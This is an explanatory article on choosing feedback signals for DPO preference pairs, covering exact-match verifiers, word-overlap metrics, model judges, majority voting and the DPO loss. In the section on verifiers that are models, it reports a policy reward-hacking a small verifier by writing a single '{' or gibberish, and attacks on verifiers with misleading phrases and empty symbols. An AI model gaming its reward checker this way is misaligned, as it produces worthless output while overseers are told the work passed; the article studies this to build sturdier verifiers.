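# Choosing feedback signals and metrics for preference pairs in language model training

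## What is a preference pair, and what does a model learn from it?

After pretraining, a language model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably write the answer a user wants. Developers work on this in a later stage called post-training, where they commonly train the model on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labeled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Training on many pairs makes text like the chosen responses more probable relative to text like the rejected ones. The model being trained is called the policy. Developers measure how far training has moved it by comparing it with the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy.

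At first, people labelled the pairs by comparing two responses and marking the one they preferred. Developers then trained a reward model on those labels to give responses a numerical score, and used reinforcement learning to make the policy score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on post-training, lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models trained with some form of DPO. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a solid model rather than the best one, and that the choice among its many variants matters far less than the base model and the data.

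So a lot depends on where the labels come from. Human labels are expensive, and most DPO data is now labelled by machine. The signal is whatever produces the score or verdict behind a label, and four kinds are common. Exact match accepts a response when its extracted final answer equals an answer key after normalisation, which removes differences in case, spacing and the like. A grade from another model comes from either a reward model or a judge, which is a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses. Word overlap metrics, such as BLEU, ROUGE and word-level F1, count the words or word sequences that a response shares with a reference answer, which is a text that someone has accepted as a good answer. Embedding similarity also needs a reference answer, but it uses an encoder model to turn both texts into vectors and scores how close the vectors are.

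### Sample, score, pick, filter, train

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran the whole procedure at Meta with two different signals, starting from the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, the policy wrote several responses, which differed because sampling is partly random. These responses are on-policy because they came from the model being trained. DPO also works with text from other models, since its loss doesn't depend on the source of a response.

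The responses were then scored. In half of the project, the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT and had no single right answer, so a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, gave each response a number. The other half used mathematics problems with known answers, and a program called Math-Verify marked each response right or wrong, counting 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer.

The two signals required different ways of picking the pair. On the chat prompts, the team used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, which is one of several possible rules. On the mathematics problems, it drew the chosen response at random from the correct responses and the rejected response at random from the incorrect ones. If the responses were all correct or all incorrect, no pair could be formed, and the team skipped the prompt for that training step. When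 the team trained on both kinds of prompt at once, this removed roughly half of the mathematics samples from each batch.

Many pipelines add a filter at this point. *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (2026), which describes a system for picking among candidate explanations, kept a pair only if the better candidate's F1 score beat the other's by more than a fixed threshold. Other filters use the judgments of the model being trained. In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on legal questions, with a stronger model writing both responses in each pair. They prompted the small model to call each response "correct" or "incorrect", compared the probabilities it gave to the two words, and kept the pairs where the balance in favour of the flawed response passed a threshold. This was meant to focus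 training on mistakes the small model was still likely to make.

Once the pairs are labelled, the model trains on them, and the process may then repeat. Offline DPO collects all its pairs before the first update. In the repeated version, the policy writes new responses at regular intervals during training, and the signal is used to label those instead. Lanchantin and colleagues varied only how often this happened, and it made a large difference. On Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the starting model got 47.4% right, offline DPO raised that to 53.7%, and DPO with new responses every 100 updates reached 58.9%. On AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline DPO, to 81.6% with new responses every ten updates, and to 83.1% with new responses at every update. All of these runs used the same reward model,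 so a weak result from offline pairs is not by itself evidence of a weak signal.

When the cycle is repeated, the choice of reference model changes how the loss is calculated. *LegalDrill* resets the reference model to the current policy in each round. Lanchantin and colleagues kept it fixed in some runs and updated it along with the policy in others.

### The loss and its gradient

DPO starts from an old model of comparisons by Bradley and Terry. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of one response winning a comparison depends only on the difference in quality:

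$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses of equal quality each win half the time. If their quality differs by 1, the better response has a 73% chance of winning, and if it differs by 3, the chance is 95%.

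Reward-model training fits r to the labels and then looks for a policy that earns high reward without straying far from the reference model. In symbols, the policy π should maximise the average of r minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number β sets the price of straying. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that this problem has an exact solution:

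$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy:

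$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same term in Z(x), so it cancels. What is left depends on nothing but probabilities that the two models can compute. Write ℓ_c and ℓ_r for the policy's log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, with the superscript "ref" for those of the reference model. The negative logarithm of the probability that the label comes out as it did is then the DPO loss:

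$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(h), \qquad h = \beta\,\big[(\ell_c - \ell_c^{\text{ref}}) - (\ell_r - \ell_r^{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Each pair therefore needs four log-probabilities: those of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The quantity h, the implicit reward gap, measures how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. It differs from the margin, which is the difference between the scores the signal gave the two responses.

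The gradient, with respect to the policy's parameters θ, shows what one update does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-h)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \ell_c - \nabla_\theta \ell_r\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the term in brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−h) weights this update. It is large while the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order and small once it firmly ranks the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

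When the policy is identical to the reference model, both differences inside h are 0, so h is 0, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is one half for every pair. If, after some updates, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 2 and that of the rejected response has fallen by 3, then with β = 0.1, h = 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the loss is 0.47 and the weight is 0.38. When h reaches 3, the weight is 0.05 and the pair has almost stopped contributing. Resetting the reference model to the current policy returns h to 0 and the weight to one half.

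Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used this to filter training data. They used a model that had already been through preference training to compute h for every pair in a dataset, then kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest h, since those produce the strongest updates. Training on that 10% beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of their comparisons.

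The value of h is also 0.5, and the loss 0.47, if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 6, even though the model is now less likely to write the chosen response. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so DPO doesn't simply teach the model to write the chosen text. Lambert notes that in a run with a small Olmo model, the gap widened while the chosen responses could still become less probable.

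The policy learns the difference between the two texts. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this precise with a simplified model of DPO in which each response is a list of features. In this model, every pair pushes the policy along the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, so the features they share cancel out. In the paper's example, the task is to find the largest element of a list, and the chosen response is max(xs). If the rejected response is min(xs), the pair contrasts taking the maximum with taking the minimum. But if it is max(0, max(xs)), which fails only when all the numbers are negative, both responses take the maximum, and the policy can learn only to drop the zero.

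The Bradley–Terry assumption fits human labels better than it fits most automatic ones. People disagree, so a 73% chance of winning can mean that about 73 of 100 labellers would prefer that response. An answer key or an overlap score gives the same winner every time. If one response always wins, the quality gap that best explains this is infinite, and the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, without limit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes a tendency of DPO to overfit when preferences are deterministic. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) had already questioned replacing pairwise preferences with a quality score for each response. The remedy from that work, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a squared loss that pulls h towards a finite target. In plain DPO,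 the growth of h is limited by the number of updates, the learning rate and the shrinking weight.

### What happens to the size of the score

The DPO loss does not record how much better the chosen response scored. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 and a pair scored 0.51 and 0.49 both enter training as two texts and an order. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) explicitly makes this criticism, though about image generators. The size of the scores can affect the result only earlier, when they are used to select the two responses or to filter pairs by margin.

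Some variants also account for the size of the preference. Offset DPO requires the chosen response to lead by an amount that grows with the strength of the preference. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the general form of such losses, which is the DPO loss with a target subtracted from the gap before applying σ. The system for picking explanations used the size more directly, multiplying each pair's loss by the difference in F1.

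Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, uses the scores themselves. It is a reinforcement learning method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, and much of the evidence on automatic signals comes from it. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt (64 of them in the original work), the signal scores each, and every response receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

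The update makes every token in a response more probable if the response scored above the group's average, which gives it a positive advantage, and less probable if it scored below, which gives it a negative advantage. The farther the score is from the average, the stronger the effect. Two further terms limit how much the policy changes in a single update and how far it drifts from the reference model.

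In GRPO, a response's advantage depends on how far its score is from the group's average, relative to the spread of the group's scores. Scores of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up the small differences. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the middle response is well above average, so GRPO reinforces it. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out the division and so keeps the absolute differences.

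*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses a numerical example to prove that GRPO and DPO are different objectives. Two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 get advantages of +1 and −1 when they are alone in a group, as any two unequal rewards would. If two more responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 are added, the first two advantages become about +1.3 and +0.4, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 to about 0.9. GRPO now reinforces the response with a reward of 0.6, whereas DPO would still push it down when it is paired with the response with a reward of 1.0, because the DPO loss for a pair depends only on that pair.

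DPO and GRPO are much more alike when the signal only marks responses as right or wrong. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, apart from GRPO's limits on update size, both push the policy along differences between right and wrong responses and differ only in how much weight they give each difference. Neither method learns from a prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong. Every GRPO advantage is then zero, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes to the lack of contrast within the prompt, and DPO has no pair to train on for the same reason.

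A developer may lose little by reducing scores to a ranking. In the chat experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues, GRPO received Athene-RM-8B's raw scores, while DPO received only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. With fresh responses at every update, DPO won 83.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons and GRPO won 75.2%. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO scored 54.3 and DPO 50.4. The two methods performed about equally on mathematics, where answers were marked only right or wrong. These results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, with one reward model for chat, but they give no sign that training on rankings alone severely hurts performance.

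Applying a GRPO result to preference pairs takes some care. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) criticises ROUGE and the embedding-based BERTScore as GRPO rewards because both give similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse responses. In a preference pair, similar scores do no harm as long as the better response scores higher. However, a small irrelevant difference is most likely to reverse the order when the scores are close.

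### One question, three answers

Suppose the prompt asks where and when two countries signed a treaty, and the reference answer is "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1951." The policy writes three responses:

- A: "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1957."
- B: "Paris, 1951."
- C: "The signing took place in the French capital in 1951."

A has the wrong year. B and C are both right.

Word-level F1 compares the words of a response with those of the reference answer, ignoring case, punctuation and order. Precision is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the response, and a word that occurs twice counts twice only if both texts have it twice. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

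$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The reference answer has eight words. A also has eight and shares seven of them, so its precision and recall are both 7/8 and its F1 is 0.875. B has two words, both in the reference answer, so its precision is 1, its recall is 2/8, or 0.25, and its F1 is 0.40. C has ten words and shares four ("the", "in" twice, and "1951"), so its precision is 0.4, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.44.

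| Signal | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (right) | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level F1, best against worst | 0.875 | 0.40 | 0.44 | A chosen, B rejected |
| Match of the whole string | no | no | no | none |
| Match of place and year | no | yes | no | B chosen, A or C rejected |
| Competent judge | no | yes | yes | B or C chosen, A rejected |

F1 produces the worst possible outcome here, with the wrong answer as the chosen response and a right answer as the rejected one. A filter on the margin would not help, because the wide margin of 0.475 would make this pair look like one of the safest in the dataset. The order of the two right answers is hardly more meaningful. If an implementation drops articles before counting, as some do, B scores 0.44 and C scores 0.40, so C becomes the rejected response instead of B.

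A toy policy can illustrate what training does with the F1 pair. It can give only these three answers and starts with a probability of one third for each. It has one adjustable number per answer, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those numbers. A DPO step on "A over B" raises A's number and lowers B's by the same amount. If that amount is 0.5, A's probability rises from 33% to 51%, B's falls to 19%, and C's falls to 31% even though C is in no pair.

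Using the scores directly would not fix the problem. GRPO on the same three F1 values gives A an advantage of about +1.4, B −0.8 and C −0.6, so it trains the model to make the wrong answer more likely and both right answers less likely.

Matching the whole string against the reference answer does no damage here, because it rejects all three responses and the pipeline drops the prompt. A rule that looks for "Paris" and "1951" is more useful, but it can mislead the model. It accepts B and correctly rejects A, but it also rejects C, because "the French capital" does not contain the word "Paris". A verifier is any program or model that decides whether an answer is correct, and it commits a false negative when it rejects a correct answer such as C. If the pipeline then draws the rejected response at random from A and C, half the time it teaches the policy to prefer one correct answer over another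 that differs only in wording and length.

A competent judge knows that Paris is the French capital and accepts both B and C, so either can be the chosen response, with A as the rejected one. But the two pairs differ in what they contrast. "B over A" compares a two-word fragment that has the right year with a full sentence that has the wrong one, so the label doesn't show whether B was preferred for its year or its brevity. "C over A" compares two full sentences, which removes that ambiguity.

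The embedding similarity score depends on the encoder, but A would probably score high. It has the same sentence structure and topic as the reference answer and shares seven of its eight words. The other word is a different year from the same decade, and the two years appear in similar kinds of text. An encoder that represents what a sentence is about is therefore unlikely to place A far from the reference answer. C might do better here than under F1, since a good encoder can place "the French capital" close to "Paris". But C would outscore A only if the encoder placed its paraphrase of the whole sentence closer to the reference answer than a copy with one digit changed.

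## When is checking the final answer against a key enough?

Checking against a key works best when a question has one right answer that can be written in only a few ways. Most mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions come close to this. The answer to the treaty question could be worded in more than one way, so a rule that searched for "Paris" rejected "the French capital". How often such mistakes happen depends on how the program finds the answer in a response and compares it with the key.

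### From a response to a verdict

A solution to a mathematics problem can run to hundreds of words, but the key covers only the last few. The checking program has to find the final answer first, so developers ask the model for a fixed format. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) told their model to reason step by step and end with "Final answer:" and the answer. For competition problems, they also put four worked examples in the prompt because the model needed them to write its answers properly in LaTeX, a markup language for formulas. A regular expression, a search pattern for text, can then pick out the answer.

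Next, normalisation turns "1,000" and "1000" into the same string. Comparing strings still fails when two correct answers have different forms, such as x(x + 1) and x² + x. Some verifiers therefore test for symbolic equivalence by parsing both answers as mathematical expressions and checking whether they are equal, for example by seeing if their difference simplifies to zero. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) studied three popular verifiers. The one from the Verl training library mostly compares strings, while Qwen-Math's verifier and Hugging Face's Math-Verify also interpret LaTeX.

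Other kinds of answers need other checking rules. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve problems with a logic solver and wrote a separate rule for each dataset. They compared option letters for multiple-choice questions, collections of entries regardless of order for logic-grid puzzles, and exact strings for arithmetic.

The developer then pairs a response the verifier accepted with one it rejected. The verdict has only two values, so all pairs have the same margin and a margin filter can't distinguish between them.

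### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

By early 2024, preference training had made models better at following general instructions but had done little for reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Pang and colleagues got large gains on reasoning from pairs labelled only by whether the final answer exactly matched the key. They started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and about 7,500 grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

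For each problem, the model wrote 30 solutions at a temperature of 0.8 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). A solution scored 1 if its final answer matched the key and 0 otherwise. The team split the solutions into a correct set and an incorrect set, and added the dataset's human-written solution to the correct set so it was never empty. It then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones in order, returning to the top of a set when that set ran out, until each problem had 10 pairs. The team dropped problems on which the model made no mistakes. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round.

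The team then trained on the pairs with DPO plus one extra term. With ℓ_c again standing for the policy's log-probability of the chosen response, and |y_c| for the length of that response in tokens, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\ell_c}{|y_c|}$$

The extra term, a negative log-likelihood weighted by α = 1, makes the loss fall when the chosen response becomes more probable. DPO alone doesn't guarantee this. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less probable under plain DPO and more probable with the extra term. After one round, the model trained with the extra term solved 73.1% of the test problems, compared with 61.8% for the model trained on the same pairs with plain DPO.

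The new model then wrote fresh solutions to the same problems. The team built new pairs and continued training, using the previous round's model as the reference model. They repeated the experiment on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Plain DPO, one round |
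|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 | 61.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – | 82.8 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – | 12.4 |

On GSM8K, ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone reached only 65.2% accuracy and made the rejected solutions more probable as well, which suggests that including wrong answers in the pairs helped. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round with fresh solutions raised it to 78.0%. Most of the benefit of repeating the cycle therefore came from the new solutions rather than from having more pairs.

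The absolute scores are outdated. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B, a model a tenth of the size, solved about 93% of GSM8K after reinforcement learning. Whether the extra likelihood term is needed may also depend on the setting. Pang and colleagues were unsure whether it would help with responses from other models, and Ganguly and colleagues' successful DPO runs used the standard loss.

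### When a prompt yields no pair

Exact match needs at least one right and one wrong response to the same prompt. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p on each try and writes k independent responses. All of them are right with probability p^k, and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of getting both kinds is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k$$

| Success rate p | Chance of a pair, k = 8 | Chance of a pair, k = 30 |
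|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 26% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 79% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |

Under this formula, a problem that the model solves one time in twenty yields pairs as rarely as one that it fails one time in twenty, so the training data concentrates on problems of middling difficulty. The number of pairs also falls as the model improves. On ARC, Pang and colleagues got about 20,000 pairs in the first round, 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model had stopped making mistakes on many of the questions. They had raised the temperature to 1.3 for the third round, hoping to get more wrong answers.

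A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many pairs it will produce. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, its accuracy is 50% and it yields no pairs. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly and colleagues had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, try each training problem three times. On AR-LSAT, a set of analytical questions from law-school admission tests, at least one try was right for 72.7% of the problems and all three were right for 48.4%, so only 24.3% had both right and wrong answers. The share was 11.5% for FOLIO, a set of logic problems, and 9.8% for the ZebraLogic puzzles. If only the final answer distinguished the responses, three samples per problem would leave most of a dataset without pairs.

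Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Reflector*, ran into the same limit with a very different task. Their model looks at screenshots from before and after an AI agent acts on a phone, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the action worked and helped with the task. The model wrote five responses for each of 880 recorded actions, and the team compared the verdicts with labels that people had audited. Responses with the right verdict could become chosen responses, and those with the wrong verdict rejected ones, up to two per action. This produced 559 pairs, so at least 321 actions produced none.

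It's hard to tell how much those 559 pairs helped, because Guo and colleagues don't report accuracy just before preference training (DPO). DPO was the last of four stages, after fine-tuning on reviewed examples, fine-tuning on GPT-5.2's responses, and GRPO. Accuracy on 1,082 test actions was 80.9% after the first stage, 78.4% after the second and 82.2% after the last. When they ran DPO before GRPO, the final accuracy was 80.4%.

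### Right answers from bad reasoning

The key checks only the final answer, but DPO trains on the whole response. Exact match puts a response on the chosen side even if the model guessed or made two errors that cancel out, and on the rejected side even if its only error is a slip in the last line.

Correct guesses are common when there are few possible answers. If a model picks at random among four options, thirty samples will almost certainly include both right and wrong answers, so the question yields a full set of pairs in which every chosen response is right by luck. With a yes-or-no verdict and five samples, as in *Q-Reflector*, a model that guesses at random produces a pair 94% of the time. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, and they did not score the explanations separately.

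Pang and colleagues expected lucky guesses to add a lot of noise on ARC, yet accuracy rose there too. One plausible reason is that guessing puts bad reasoning in both the chosen and rejected responses. If both are equally flawed, their flaws mostly cancel out over many pairs, and the pairs waste computation more than they reinforce bad reasoning. Training is more likely to reinforce bad reasoning when one kind of it reliably leads to the right letter, because it then appears repeatedly in the chosen responses.

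Ganguly and colleagues dealt with the problem by checking more than the answer. Their models translate a question into a small program in a formal language called SMT-LIB, and a solver called Z3 tests whether the program's statements can all be true together. The team sorted 14,307 runs by the larger model into classes. In the 10,785 "Gold" runs, the answer matched the key, the run ended properly, the solver returned a verdict, and the program passed checks that it was not trivial and that it represented the question. Another 464 were "Silver", meaning the answer was right but the program gave it little support, and 2,995 were "Rejected". Only Gold runs could be the chosen response in a pair. Silver runs could be the rejected one, so some pairs contrasted two right answers and taught the model to prefer the better-supported one.

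Their 4-billion-parameter model got 85.6% of attempts right before this training, 96.0% after fine-tuning on Gold runs and 97.0% after DPO. The share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 89.2% and then 91.7%. Most of both gains came from fine-tuning. On five harder benchmarks, the team compared DPO with further fine-tuning that used the same amount of computation. DPO was slightly more accurate per attempt (60.3% against 59.1%), and the two tied on problems solved in all four attempts.

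The extra checks on the program made very little difference to accuracy. Fine-tuning on runs filtered without the tests for triviality and for representing the question gave 58.3% accuracy on the harder benchmarks, compared with 58.5% with those tests. This is one comparison with one small model, and it concerns fine-tuning, not preference pairs. The tests were also fairly permissive, since they rely on matching pieces of text. Still, the result suggests that a key can be enough when only the final answer matters. People who intend to rely on the reasoning, such as users of a solver-backed proof, have more reason to check it.

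### Right answers that the rules turn down

Huang and colleagues measured how often rule-based verifiers make mistakes. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, had several models answer them, and asked GPT-4o whether each answer agreed with the key. Two people checked GPT-4o's labels on 1,000 examples and agreed with nearly all of them.

False positives were very rare, since about 99% or more of the answers the rules accepted were right. False negatives were much more common. The table shows each verifier's recall, the share of right answers it accepted, for responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model. WebInstruct-Verified, a fifth dataset, covers subjects such as physics and finance.

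| Verifier | MATH | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 88% | 47% |

In one case the key was π/4 and the model answered 45°. In another the key gave a number of combinations as C(n, 4), and the model expanded it to n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. The verifiers did worse on stronger models because those models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms. A rule that seems adequate at the start of a project can therefore become less accurate as the model improves.

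In preference training, false negatives are a particular problem on easy prompts. If all eight responses are right, there should be no pair, but the checker can create one by rejecting a response for unusual notation, and the policy then learns to avoid that notation. A developer who wants a uniform format may not mind, but such a pair doesn't help the policy learn correctness. Ganguly and colleagues found a few Rejected runs in which the answer was right and only the format was wrong.

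Huang and colleagues tested the effect of false negatives with GRPO, so their training results concern using the verdict directly as a reward, not building preference pairs from it. Training with the rule-based Math-Verify as the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%. With a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model rechecked every answer that Math-Verify rejected and could overrule it, the average reached 57.3%. Longer training with the rules alone did not close the gap. For general science, where the rules miss about half of the right answers, a hybrid verifier led by 3.6 points.

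### Verifiers that are models

A model can match 45° with π/4 without a hand-written rule, but it can also make mistakes that no rule would make, and a policy in training may learn to exploit them. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model from their hybrid verifier. On the difficult answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, rose from 68% to 73%. But it was worse than the original model as a reward for GRPO. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct fell. The policy had learned to write a single character such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The best version of that policy averaged 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% for a policy trained with rules alone. On the Skywork-OR1 problems it reached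 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rules.

The team then attacked a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The table shows how often the verifiers accepted three of these kinds as correct.

| Verifier | Misleading opening phrase | Empty symbols | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The small model before fine-tuning | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
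| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Larger models were generally harder to fool, though a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model still accepted 12% of the worthless answers on average. Among the small verifiers, xVerify was the hardest to fool. It gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues think written reasoning makes a verifier more vulnerable because a misleading phrase can influence it. They also ran GRPO with xVerify as the second check, and its verdicts stayed consistent with GPT-4o's until the end of training.

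The small model before fine-tuning was easy to fool in this test, but the policy never exploited it during training. So neither accuracy on a fixed set of answers nor one trouble-free training run shows whether a verifier will resist being exploited. Huang and colleagues did not test this with preference pairs, but offline pairs should be less exposed because the policy writes its responses before learning anything from the verifier. That protection weakens with each new round, because a trick that appears in chosen responses becomes more common in the next set.

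A verifier can also be much smaller than a language model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trained an encoder with 210 million parameters to read a question, a response and the reference answer and estimate the probability that the response is correct. The training data was about a million examples labelled by a larger model, whose labels agreed with human ones 97.5% of the time. Using responses from 36 models on 15 tasks, the paper compared the encoder with a baseline that searched for "Final answer:" with a regular expression and then applied a suitable rule.

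| Task type | Regular expression and rule | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |
| Answers from a given passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |

These figures are the share of verdicts that were correct. The rule for answers from a passage was a word overlap score, ROUGE-L, because exact match would have been even stricter. Some failures occurred because the program couldn't find the answer. Llama-3 70B, for example, didn't follow the requested format on more than 60% of the mathematics problems. In other cases the program found the answer but failed to match it to the key. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on the passage questions, yet the rules underestimated its accuracy by 28.7 points, often because its answers were too wordy.

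The difference matters when running the encoder only some of the time to save computation. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran it only where the regular expression found no answer, accuracy on the passage questions rose just from 73.0% to 75.2%. The hybrid verifier of Huang and colleagues rechecks every answer the rules reject, so it can correct both kinds of failure.

The encoder is fast enough to label large datasets, taking about 200 milliseconds per response on a laptop processor. However, it was built for evaluation, and the original work did not train a policy on its verdicts. Like xVerify, it gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, which is encouraging, but nobody has shown that it resists exploitation by a policy trained on its verdicts.

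### A majority vote instead of a key

Many problems have no answer key. For these, a developer can have the model answer each problem several times and treat the most common answer as correct, on the assumption that wrong answers tend to vary while correct ones agree. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used this method to build preference pairs from eight responses per problem. The chosen response had the most common answer and the rejected response had the least common one. A pair was used only if at least half of the responses agreed on the most common answer. Each pair's loss was multiplied by the difference in votes divided by eight, so a pair with six votes against one had a weight of 0.625.

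With Llama-3 8B, this worked almost as well as having the key. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.2% to 63.9% after two rounds, while the method of Pang and colleagues, which used the key, reached 64.3% from the same start. Training on pairs labelled by a reward model reached only 50.1%, even though the reward model's training data had included GSM8K problems.

Voting makes pairs run out quickly, because training on votes makes the model's answers to the same problem agree more often. Prasad and colleagues could use about 5,300 of the original GSM8K problems in the first round and 1,400 in the second, when they also raised the required share of votes to 70%. They made up the difference with new model-written problems and sampled eight more responses per problem at a higher temperature to find responses to reject.

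A majority vote measures how often a model's responses agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed this for DPO with fresh pairs in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and separated two kinds of error. In the first, the model's most likely answer is right, but an unlucky sample produces a different majority. The chance of this falls exponentially with the number of responses. In the second, the model's most likely answer is wrong, and more responses make a wrong majority more likely. For example, if a model gets a yes-or-no question right 40% of the time, a vote of five responses gives the wrong label 68% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that without outside information, a confident wrong majority generally can't be distinguished from a confident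 right one. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority rose sharply with difficulty, so votes are least reliable on the problems where a model has most to learn.

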